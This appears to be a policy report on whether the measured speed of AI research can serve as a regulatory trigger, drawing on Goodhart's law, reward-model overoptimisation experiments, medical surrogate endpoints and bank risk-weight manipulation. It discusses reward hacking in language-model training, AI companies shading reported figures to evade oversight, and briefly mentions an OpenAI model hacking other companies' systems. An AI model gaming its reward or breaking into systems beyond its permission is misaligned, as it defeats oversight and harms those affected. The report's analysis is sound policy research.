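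The relationship between a measure and what it is meant to track can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low beyond the speeds it was built for. METR's time horizon has a similar limit at about 16 hours. As *Embedded Agency* points out, extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, since data from the ordinary range gives little warning of them.

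In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and what it is meant to track. Suppose a regulator worried about rapid progress makes companies wait six months between releases. The best public score will rise more slowly, but research inside the companies can continue as before. The regulator has acted on a step between the research and the score, so the slower rise doesn't show whether research slowed down. This can happen even if the regulator had measured the old relationship between research and scores perfectly. Medicine has the same problem with drugs that improve a test result without helping the patient.

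Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. Suppose a company's index score rises from 130 to 145 in one year and to 175 in the next, so its yearly gain doubles from 15 points to 30. If the company tunes the middle model to the benchmarks and adds 2 points to its score, the first gain rises to 17 and the second falls to 28, which reduces the ratio from 2 to 1.65. If a typical score has an error of about 3 points, nobody could detect the 2-point increase from the scores alone.

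Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where people already had other aims from cases where the regulator's incentive creates the problem. They call the second kind a cobra effect, after a story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. A trigger can easily have this effect, because a company has little reason to inflate its baseline until a duty depends on it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The category does cover very different tactics, and a regulator would need to know which to expect.

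A company can also change what it works on. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker has several tasks and an employer rewards only the measurable ones, the worker puts less effort into the others. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus. Campbell describes an employment office where staff rushed through interviews when they were rated on how many they did, and concentrated on the easiest cases when they were rated on how many people they placed in jobs. Under a rule based on benchmark scores, an AI company could put more work into abilities that the benchmarks miss, which would slow its measured progress but not necessarily its total progress.

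### What a threshold adds

Most of these problems affect any measure that people care about. A threshold adds another, because a tiny change in the reported number can remove the entire regulatory duty.

Suppose a company must take on a burden *P* if it reports a rate of 2 or more. It can shade its report by giving a rate that is lower than the true one by some amount *g*. A little shading is easy, for instance by choosing a convenient starting date. More shading requires riskier steps, such as hiding a model from the evaluators. A simple model sets the burden of shading at *c*·*g*²/2, where a larger *c* means that shading is harder. Doubling the amount of shading then quadruples its burden.

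A company whose true rate is above 2 only needs to shade enough to land just under the threshold. It will do so if the cost is less than the burden:

*c*·*g*²/2 < *P*, or *g* < √(2*P*/*c*)

With *P* = 1 and *c* = 8, the limit is √(2/8) = 0.5, so every company with a true rate from 2 to 2.5 reports just under 2. A company at 2.6 reports its true rate, because hiding the excess would cost 1.44, more than the duty. Companies below 2 also report their true rates. The reports therefore pile up just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching, and none fall between 2 and 2.5.

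If audits make shading four times as costly, *c* rises to 32 and the limit falls to 0.25. Because the limit falls only with the square root of *c*, the regulator has to quadruple the cost of shading to halve the gap. The burdens in the table below are arbitrary, but they show how much the duty matters.

| Duty | Burden (*P*) | Difficulty of shading (*c*) | Most that a company will shade | True rates that escape |
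| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short report | 1/16 | 8 | 0.125 | 2 to 2.125 |
| Audit | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 to 2.5 |
| Audit, with shading harder | 1 | 32 | 0.25 | 2 to 2.25 |
| Licence | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Licence, with shading harder | 4 | 32 | 0.5 | 2 to 2.5 |

In this example, a company facing a licence could triple its rate of progress before it was worth admitting that the rate had doubled.

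If the duty instead grew gradually, with each unit of reported progress costing the company an amount *b*, the company would shade its report until shading it further cost as much as it saved, which happens at *g* = *b*/*c*. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 8, every company would understate its rate by 0.125. The reported levels would be wrong, but differences between companies and changes over time would still be accurate. A threshold leaves most reports accurate but distorts those near the line, which are the ones the decision depends on.

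A regulator who could predict the shading could compensate by writing a lower threshold into the rule. With *P* = 1 and *c* = 8, a written threshold of 1.5 would cover every company whose true rate was above 2, since none would shade by more than 0.5. Lucas thought this kind of forecast possible under a well-understood rule. But *P* and *c* differ between companies, and the regulator would have to guess both. The lower threshold would also impose the duty on a scrupulous company with a true rate of 1.6, while a less scrupulous one at 1.9 would avoid the duty by shading.

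#### Bunching in France

Many French labour rules begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that they clustered just below 50 employees, with a sharp drop in numbers at the threshold. They estimated that the cost of the rules to firms was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, so a fairly modest burden was enough to produce a visible cluster.

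The French data cover a very large number of firms, so the cluster is easy to see. Five AI companies reporting every quarter would produce only 20 figures a year, so a few reports of 1.9 would not prove shading. METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic is not evidence of shading either, although it looks suspicious given the model, because METR calculated it from the unredacted data and a rate near 2 may be correct. An AI regulator could not rely on the pattern of the companies' reports, so it would have to look for shading inside the companies.

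A French firm can stay under the threshold by misreporting its staff numbers or by not hiring a fiftieth person. The economists were concerned about the growth that France lost when firms stayed small, but a real slowdown in AI research might be what the regulator wanted. If a company with a true rate of 2.2 slowed its research to 1.9 to avoid a licence, everyone else would gain some time to prepare. If it only changed how it calculated the rate, they would gain no time and would believe that progress was slower than it was.

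#### How well the model fits AI companies

The model assumes that a company knows its own true rate, but METR's wide range for Anthropic makes this doubtful. Such uncertainty makes shading easier, because when several defensible methods give different answers, a company can choose the answer it prefers without lying. Anthropic published both of its conflicting estimates of the acceleration up to Mythos Preview, but under a licence it would have had a strong reason to prefer the smaller one. Fixing the method in advance would remove that choice and so raise *c*, even without an audit.

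The model also assumes that companies only want to look slow. A wish to impress investors would offset part of the duty's burden, and a company that gained more from the publicity than it lost from the duty would overstate its pace. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold fits the model's prediction for a light duty, particularly since the company had already begun much of the work that the threshold triggered. Its openness under a voluntary policy is therefore weak evidence of what it or its competitors would report if they needed a licence.

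### Experiments with reward models

Machine learning researchers can run controlled experiments on over-optimisation, the stage at which pushing a measure further harms the goal. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and the language model learns to score well on it.

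In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested what happens when this training goes too far. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called it the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models to predict its labels. Then they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold standard.

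They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The other was simply to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score continued to rise. For the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. The term α is the initial gain for each unit of *d*, and β is how quickly it wears off. The score is highest at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and is back to zero when *d* is 10.

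Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The decline was therefore regular enough to forecast, at least in this setting. Noise alone could not explain the decline, because under the formula for regressional Goodhart, the true value rises more slowly than the reading but never falls.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. In the reinforcement learning tests, a penalty for moving too far from the original model worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score for the same amount of movement.

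The models in these results are now old, all of them from the GPT-3 family. The "truth" was also another model, and no one in the experiment was trying to deceive a regulator. But the experiment shows that a measure can stop tracking the real outcome even when no one intends to deceive. It also contradicts the popular version of the law, because optimising the proxy improved the real outcome up to the peak.

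El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. Suppose that readings of an index usually vary by about 3 points, but that one in a hundred is 20 points too high because benchmark answers leaked into the training data. The highest of a hundred ordinary readings would be only about 7 or 8 points above average, so optimising for the highest reading would probably select one inflated by a leak.

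*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form of the law and drops the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. That assumption would suit regulation poorly, because in the shading model the gap between the reported and true rates depends entirely on the true rate. The gap is zero below 2, grows to 0.5 as the true rate reaches 2.5, and then returns to zero.

### Which measures survive

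Campbell noticed that some public statistics remained reliable. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census. He thought this was because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while until recently little had depended on the census. In terms of the model, *P* was small for the census. A rate of AI progress that led only to a short confidential report would have a similar advantage.

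Outside checks can also protect a measure by making manipulation harder to hide. In a school experiment in Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that contractors who earned more when pupils' test scores improved had taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell still thought such tests could be good indicators when teachers were simply teaching the subject. He also thought using several imperfect indicators would help, though he acknowledged that others doubted it. For AI, several indicators would help most if a company could not lower them all in the same way, such as by keeping its best model out of every test.

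A measure is best protected against gaming when the easiest way to change it is to change the thing it measures. To report less computing power, a company has to use less or falsify records that its chip suppliers and data centres can contradict. But it can get its staff to report a smaller productivity gain by rewording the survey.

The measures that best show whether AI is speeding up research are easier to distort than some others. Computing power is harder to distort, but it can grow just because a company has raised more money. Staff surveys and ratings of whether people or AI did the work track AI's contribution more directly, but the company writes the questions and supplies the answers. Public benchmark scores fall in between, because outsiders can retest the models a company releases but not the ones it keeps to itself.

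## What did medicine learn from surrogate endpoints?

A measure can mislead a regulator even if nobody distorts it. Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades because they often judge a drug by a surrogate endpoint, which is a laboratory measurement or physical sign used in place of an outcome such as survival. Common examples are blood pressure, cholesterol and tumour size.

Researchers use surrogate endpoints mainly to save time. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) explains that replacing a rare or distant event with a more frequent or earlier one can make a trial smaller or shorter, and that some trials would not be feasible otherwise. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial of the drug finasteride for preventing prostate cancer, which might have needed more than 50,000 men to show a reduction in deaths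 or symptoms. Counting cancers found in biopsies instead reduced the number needed to about a third of that.

Regulators would watch the speed of AI research for a similar reason. A catastrophe would be the clearest evidence of danger, but they want to act before one happens, so they would use the rate of progress as a surrogate for the risk. Medicine has a record of how often such surrogates lead to the wrong decision.

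### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients have almost four times the risk of dying from heart complications, often suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them, although no trial had shown that they prevented deaths.

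The US government had funded a pilot study in 1982. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes how the pilot compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients, too few to show any effect on deaths. With about 100 patients in each group, even a drug that doubled a 5% death rate would have caused only about five extra deaths, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The full trial, CAST, began in 1987. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Before the main comparison, the researchers openly gave each patient the drugs to find one that worked. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* reports that they sought drugs that suppressed 80% to 90% of the irregular beats. If a drug worked, they randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. This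 design tested the surrogate under the most favorable conditions, because it excluded patients whose heartbeat the drugs could not control.

In 1989 the researchers stopped using encainide and flecainide early. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review article, gives the risk of death from arrhythmia as 3.6 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 7.9. The risk of death from any cause was 2.5 times as high, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The final count, after an average of ten months, was as follows:

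| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Moricizine, too, increased the risk of death when a second trial continued testing it in patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias.

Doctors would have struggled to notice the extra deaths in their own practice. ACC's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 95% of patients on placebo were alive after a year, compared with 90% on the drugs. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect to lose one in a year without the drugs and two with them, and could reasonably blame both deaths on heart disease, especially since the patients' heart recordings would have made the treatment look effective.

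A finding about a surrogate can be as hard to generalise as the surrogate itself. CAST tested only high-risk patients who had had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for applying the trial's result to many other heart conditions.

### How a surrogate can fail

Fleming and DeMets sum up the problem in the phrase "A correlate does not a surrogate make". Extra heartbeats did predict death, but doctors needed to know whether changing the heartbeat with a particular drug would change the risk of death, which a correlation among untreated patients cannot show.

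The paper describes four ways a surrogate can fail. For each one, the table adds the corresponding failure of a rule based on the rate of AI progress, with the regulation in place of the treatment.

| Why the surrogate fails | Medical example | Possible counterpart for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is not on the causal path to the outcome | Bringing down a fever does not cure the infection behind it | Spacing out releases flattens public scores while research continues |
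| The treatment affects only one of several causes | A drug makes the heart pump more blood, but high pressure in the lungs still limits exercise | A company slows down but still loses oversight of its automated research |
| The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate | Interferon prevents infections without changing the expected blood tests | Better security reduces the danger but leaves the rate unchanged |
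| The treatment has separate effects of its own | Heart drugs suppress extra beats and raise the death rate | A licence slows careful companies and lets a careless one take the lead |

Fleming and DeMets think the last of these is usually the most plausible explanation. Older cholesterol treatments seem to have failed this way. Across 50 randomised trials of diets and older drugs, treatment lowered cholesterol by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. Lower cholesterol did accompany lower mortality in a later Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, a newer drug, which reduced cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

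The interferon example shows the opposite error, in which a surrogate hides a real benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get dangerous infections because their immune cells cannot kill bacteria properly. Researchers testing interferon first planned to measure only whether those cells improved, but before the trial began, they changed the plan to count infections. Serious infections fell by 70%, with no detectable change in the cells. Under the original plan, they would have discarded an effective treatment. A regulator who looked only at the rate of AI progress could make the same mistake by rejecting a safety measure that worked without slowing research.

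#### Blood pressure

Blood pressure has a better record. In a large early trial, mortality was 17% lower among people with mild hypertension whose treatment programme began with diuretics, drugs that make the body shed salt and water. A later trial in older people confirmed that low-dose diuretics reduced strokes and heart attacks. Fleming and DeMets accept lower blood pressure as a reliable sign that these drugs benefit patients.

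They did not extend that trust to newer drugs. By 1996 two classes, ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers, made up nearly half of hypertension treatment and could cost 30 times as much as diuretics. Yet no completed randomised trial had tested whether either class prevented heart disease or deaths in people with hypertension alone.

A large American trial called ALLHAT later compared drugs from both classes directly with a diuretic. Rates of heart attack and coronary death were similar, as the surrogate had predicted. But patients on another blood pressure drug, doxazosin, developed heart failure about twice as often as those on the diuretic, so the researchers stopped that comparison early. The doxazosin result shows that a surrogate can miss an important difference between treatments even when it has decades of good evidence behind it.

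### How researchers validate a surrogate

Prentice proposed a strict definition. A surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The central condition is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome:

*f*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*T* | *S*)

Here *T* is the true outcome, *S* is the surrogate, *Z* is the treatment, and *f* is the probability of each outcome given what is known.

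Suppose that 3% of patients die within a year if their extra heartbeats stop, and 8% die if the extra beats continue. The extra beats stop in 20% of patients on a placebo and in 80% of patients on either of two drugs. The first drug affects survival only by suppressing the extra beats. The second also adds 5 percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

| | Placebo | Drug with no other effects | Drug with a separate harm |
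| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra beats stop | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Deaths if they stop | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| Deaths if they continue | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| Deaths overall | 7% | 4% | 9% |

In all three groups, patients whose extra beats stop are less likely to die, so the correlation holds. Both drugs have the same effect on the surrogate, but only the first meets Prentice's condition, because with the second, a patient whose extra beats have stopped has an 8% risk of dying instead of 3%. The risk therefore still depends on which treatment the patient received.

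Prentice stressed that a surrogate's validity depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of two blood pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol.

*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) restates his approach as four criteria: the treatment must affect the surrogate, the treatment must affect the true outcome, the surrogate must predict the true outcome, and the condition above must hold. The paper also explains why these criteria are hard to apply. Researchers usually want a surrogate because they have no convincing evidence of an effect on the true outcome, which the second criterion requires. The fourth is hard to establish because failing to find any remaining effect of the treatment does not prove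 that there is none, especially in a small trial.

An earlier alternative was to calculate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. In two ovarian cancer trials, the treatment's effect on the logarithm of survival time was 0.149 before adjusting for the surrogate and −0.051 after. The proportion explained was therefore 1 − (−0.051/0.149), or 134%, which makes no sense as a share.

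#### Comparing many trials

Buyse and colleagues instead ask how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome from one trial to the next. For each trial, they estimate both effects and plot them as a single point. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use a new drug's effect on the surrogate to predict its effect on survival. In the simplest version, the measure of fit is

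*R*² = (covariance of the two effects)²/(variance of the surrogate effect × variance of the true effect)

It runs from 0, where the surrogate effect is useless for prediction, to 1, where the prediction is perfect.

One analysis of advanced ovarian cancer used four trials with 1,194 patients. Four data points would have been too few, so the analysis treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit, for a total of 50. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and *R*² was about 0.94. With an *R*² that high, the typical error in predicting a treatment's effect on survival is about a quarter of what it would be without the surrogate (√0.06 ≈ 0.24).

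The gain in time was modest, because most patients died within a year of progression. A surrogate that occurs shortly before the outcome is likely to be easier to validate, but it gives less warning.

Buyse and colleagues' other example was macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. The surrogate was a patient's change in vision after six months, and the true outcome was the change on the same eye test after a year. Across 36 treatment centres, *R*² was 0.69, so using the surrogate still left more than half of the typical prediction error (√0.31 ≈ 0.56). They judged this *R*² too low for the six-month reading to be a reliable substitute for the one-year reading.

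HIV researchers had hoped that a rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus destroys, would show that a drug was delaying AIDS. Fleming and DeMets reviewed 16 major trials, in half of which treatment delayed AIDS or death. The CD4 count improved significantly in seven of the eight successful trials, but also in six of the eight unsuccessful ones. Treatment therefore worked in 54% of the trials where the count improved (7 out of 13), only slightly more than the 50% across all 16 trials.

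A doctor can't tell from a value such as 0.69 what to do about a particular drug. *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) therefore proposed a measure in the surrogate's own units, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true outcome. Suppose past trials suggest that each month's delay in progression brings half a month of extra survival, and that the predicted total could be off by two months either way. A three-month delay predicts 1.5 months of extra survival, but the range runs from −0.5 to 3.5 months, which includes zero. The delay has to exceed four months before the whole range is positive, so the surrogate threshold effect is four months.

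Ideally, a regulator would set a threshold for the rate of AI progress the same way, by finding the smallest speed-up that reliably predicts more danger. Anthropic's factor of two and OpenAI's factor of five are not based on such a finding.

Validation can also fail after a great deal of work. Oba, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) describe an analysis of 20 trials in advanced stomach cancer, with 4,069 patients. Treatment effects on progression-free survival were only moderately correlated with effects on overall survival, so the researchers could not validate it as a surrogate, although a very similar one had worked for ovarian cancer.

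### Accelerated approval

Drug regulators sometimes accept a surrogate before it has been validated. Since 1992, the FDA has had an accelerated approval pathway for serious conditions. It lets a company sell a drug whose effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, but the company must then run a trial to confirm that benefit.

The FDA approved the heart failure drug flosequinan because it improved patients' ability to exercise, on condition that researchers complete a trial of its effect on deaths. The required trial found a 43% higher risk of death, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug, but patients had been taking it in the meantime.

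Cancer drugs approved on surrogate endpoints have a mixed record. Asianet Newsable's *Replimune's First Commercial Drug Arrives* cites an analysis of accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017. The FDA converted 63% to full approval, 22% were withdrawn, and 15% were still unresolved after more than five years. But the FDA can convert an approval on the basis of another surrogate, so 63% overstates the share of drugs shown to benefit patients. In the underlying study, published in *JAMA* in 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that only 20 of the 46 approvals (43%) had led to confirmatory evidence of longer survival or better quality of life. Some of the other drugs may still help patients, since some trials were unfinished or had not measured those outcomes well.

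Many approvals based on surrogates never came with this duty to confirm, so a measure that begins as a temporary substitute can easily become the permanent standard. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most adult cancer approvals over two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints.

Confirmatory trials also tend to run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 approved applications had unfinished confirmatory trials, and in 35 of them at least one trial had missed its original completion date. Once a company is selling a drug, it can lose the approval if the trial fails. Patients also have less reason to join a trial that might give them the older treatment, much as the software developers METR studied became unwilling to work without AI.

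Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months. The Act also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval when a company fails to do the trial or the drug fails to show a benefit.

#### Recent practice

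The FDA still relies heavily on surrogates. The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM* (2026) reports that the agency granted iberdomide accelerated approval for multiple myeloma in September 2026. Earlier that year, the FDA approved Replimune's melanoma treatment, Tudriqev, based on a 24.2% response rate to the drug combination among 91 patients. Complete survival data are due in 2030. A requirement to confirm a drug's benefit does little if the company cannot pay for the study, and according to Asianet Newsable, Replimune expected its money to last only into early 2027, before even the interim survival analysis.

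In February 2026 the FDA also made one main trial, instead of two, its default requirement for new drugs. BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026) notes that companies must add supporting evidence, and that analysts expect the agency to ask for further studies when a trial uses a short-term surrogate. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* says that two-thirds of comparable drugs approved in 2024 already relied on a single trial. Still, without a second trial, regulators are less likely to discover that the first result was due to chance.

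People still disagree about whether the accelerated pathway is too lenient. In April 2026, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses the value of drugs, published proposals for reform that include choosing surrogates more carefully and scoring the quality of trials to spot early which ones are likely to run late (Newsmax, *Report Calls for More Scrutiny in FDA Drug Approvals*, 2026). The National Pharmaceutical Council, whose members include large drug companies, replied that the pathway was "largely working as intended".

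### How far the analogy holds

The drugs tested in CAST did suppress extra heartbeats, so nobody had to falsify a heart recording to make them look good. The harm came by another route, which makes this a causal failure in the terms of Goodhart's law. Commercial interests may still have influenced which evidence doctors saw. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that the history of these drugs is a case of massive sponsorship bias. If he is right, some of the evidence was also distorted, but that cannot explain why more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

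A patient's heartbeat does not change in response to the FDA's rules, but an AI company can understate its rate of research progress to stay below a regulatory threshold. Better audits would help with this, but not with the causal failures seen in medicine, where a treatment can improve a surrogate endpoint without improving the outcome it is meant to predict.

The larger difference is that AI regulators have less evidence with which to validate a surrogate. Buyse and colleagues found that even four trials were too few unless they were split by hospital. AI regulators have no past case in which researchers measured a speed-up and then linked it to harm. There have been incidents, such as when an OpenAI model hacked into other companies' systems, but nobody knows whether slower research would have prevented them. There is no placebo group, and the few leading companies use similar methods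 and respond to one another, so they would not count as independent trials. At present, no one could calculate a meaningful *R*² or surrogate threshold effect for the speed of AI research.

The case for using the rate therefore depends on the causal argument about lost time. Doctors also had a causal argument for suppressing extra heartbeats, and they believed it for years. The argument about time starts from simple arithmetic, but a regulator would still have to check whether safeguards were keeping up.

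A misleading surrogate may do less harm in an AI trigger than in drug approval. Drug regulators use surrogates to decide whether to permit a drug, so a misleading result can expose thousands of people to a harmful one. An AI trigger imposes a duty when the rate of progress rises, so a misleading rise might lead only to an unnecessary report. The situation would be closer to CAST if a regulator treated a flat rate as proof of safety and relaxed other rules because of it.

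Fleming and DeMets make a similar distinction in medicine. They recommend using surrogates in early trials, where researchers decide whether a drug deserves a larger study, but rarely in the definitive trials that follow. Likewise, a rising rate of AI progress could be reason to examine a company more closely long before it is enough to conclude how dangerous the company's work is.

Accelerated approval offers a way to act on such evidence before it is settled. A regulator could rely on the rate provisionally, as long as someone was required to find out whether it was a good guide. If the rate doubled, the regulator could check, without waiting for a catastrophe, whether dangerous capabilities arrived sooner than planned and whether safeguards were late. Medicine's experience suggests starting that study before the rule takes effect and securing the money for it, because companies that benefit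 from leaving the question unresolved have little reason to hurry.

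## What did banking learn from capital ratios?

Bank regulators also rely on an indirect measure of danger, the capital ratio, but banks calculate much of it themselves and save money when it looks better.

That measure is the capital ratio. A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, mostly deposits, and partly with capital, the money its shareholders stand to lose. Suppose a bank has made loans of 100, funded by 92 of deposits and 8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders lose 5 and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay 9, the capital is gone and the bank can't repay all its depositors.

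Regulators therefore set a minimum amount of capital, and require more of it for riskier assets. To do this, they multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight. If the loans in the example have a weight of 100%, the bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 and a ratio of 8/100, which just meets a minimum of 8%.

Now suppose the bank's own model lowers the average weight to 80%. The same loans count as 80, and the ratio is 8/80 = 10%. The bank's loans and capital haven't changed, but it now needs only 6.4 of capital and can replace the other 1.6 with borrowed money. If it does, a loss of 7 that it would previously have survived makes it insolvent. Banks have a reason to do this because they usually regard capital as more expensive than debt. Mariathasan and Merrouche point out in *Capital adequacy and hidden risk* that understating risk then lowers a bank's funding costs.

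### From fixed weights to internal models

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from major economies, agreed on the first international standard, now known as Basel I. The committee set the weights itself, at 0% for the government debt of most rich countries, 20% for loans to banks in those countries, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for ordinary business loans.

No bank could argue with these weights, but they were crude. Loans to a solid manufacturer and a struggling start-up both counted in full, although the start-up would pay more interest. A bank could therefore earn more by making riskier loans, without holding any extra capital.

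Basel II, agreed in 2004, addressed this by letting banks estimate the risk of their own loans once a supervisor had approved their models. In the simpler version for business loans, the bank estimates each borrower's chance of default within a year, and a formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement:

capital = share lost in a default × (default rate in a very bad year − average default rate) × adjustment for the length of the loan

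The formula uses the bank's estimate of the average default rate to calculate the rate in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. If the bank estimates 1%, the formula gives a bad-year rate of about 14%. With the standard assumptions of a 45% loss in default and a loan of two and a half years, the capital requirement is 0.45 × (14% − 1%) × 1.26, or about 7.4% of the loan. The table compares this with a lower and a higher estimate.

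| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required for a loan of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 70% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 92% | 7.4 |
| 1.5% | 106% | 8.4 |

A bank that estimates its borrowers' annual probability of default at 0.5% instead of 1.5% needs a third less capital. Among 200 borrowers, that is the difference between one expected default a year and three, so a supervisor could easily attribute the extra defaults to luck rather than to an understated risk.

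### Evidence of under-reporting

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) used data on individual German loans to compare banks' estimates with what happened to the loans. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, but supervisors certified the banks' models one portfolio at a time. According to a Cato Institute research brief, supervisors delayed each approval until they felt comfortable that the model was reliable. As a result, a bank could use its own models for some loans and the standard weights for others, in the same year and the same economy.

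Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models predicted. Loans that banks made under the models had lower risk weights than other loans, but higher rates of default and loss. If the true chance of default were 1.5%, errors of this size would make the capital requirement in the table an eighth to a third too low.

An honest bank could have made the same mistake, for instance by fitting its model to the calm years before the financial crisis. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans they made under the models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. The interest rates are especially useful evidence because the banks set them with their own money at stake. In a 2021 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues add that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it.

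Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The manipulation of basel risk-weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 OECD countries, all of which eventually got approval to use their own models for credit risk. After approval, the banks' risk-weighted assets fell as a share of their total assets. The fall persisted when they controlled for the mix of assets, so it was not just a result of banks buying safer ones. They also concluded that more accurate measurement of risk could not explain all of it.

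The pattern across banks also suggests manipulation. Mariathasan and Merrouche found larger falls at banks with little capital, in countries with weak legal powers of supervision, and where supervisors had many such banks to oversee. There is little reason to expect this pattern if the falls came only from better measurement. However, comparing banks before and after approval cannot show how much of any one bank's fall was due to manipulation.

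#### Trading risk

Banks also model the risk of the securities they trade. Under the rules in force at the time of the financial crisis, a bank reported its value-at-risk, a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days. It then needed capital of roughly

*k* × value-at-risk

where *k* started at 3 and could rise to 4, depending on how often the bank's losses had exceeded its own figure over the past year. With about 250 trading days a year, an accurate model should produce two or three of these exceptions. Up to four cost the bank nothing, and ten or more raised *k* to 4.

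Suppose the true value-at-risk is 10, so an honest bank needs capital of 30. If the bank reports 7.5 instead, and its daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution, it can expect about ten exceptions a year. Its capital requirement is then 4 × 7.5 = 30, the same as before. The scale cancels the gain from under-reporting but adds no further penalty, although a supervisor could also order the bank to fix its model. The bank still benefits for a time, because its requirement falls immediately and *k* rises only after the losses occur. If it reports 9, it can expect four or five exceptions a year, so in many years *k* would not rise at all.

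Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, used these exceptions to detect under-reporting. They found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported risk substantially more often in the next quarter. In their 2014 draft, exceptions tripled after a one-standard-deviation fall in capital. The Basel rules create a jump in the benefit of under-reporting, and the evidence they drew from that jump supported the view that banks under-reported to save capital. Sizova later found evidence of under-reporting in a larger data set she collected by hand.

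Banks under-reported risk especially often when the whole financial system was under stress. *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a World Economic Forum column, concludes that banks' own risk measures are least informative when accuracy matters most. A company's own figures for the speed of its AI research could fail in the same way, because accurate figures would be most needed during a real speed-up, when the company would also have the strongest reason to understate them.

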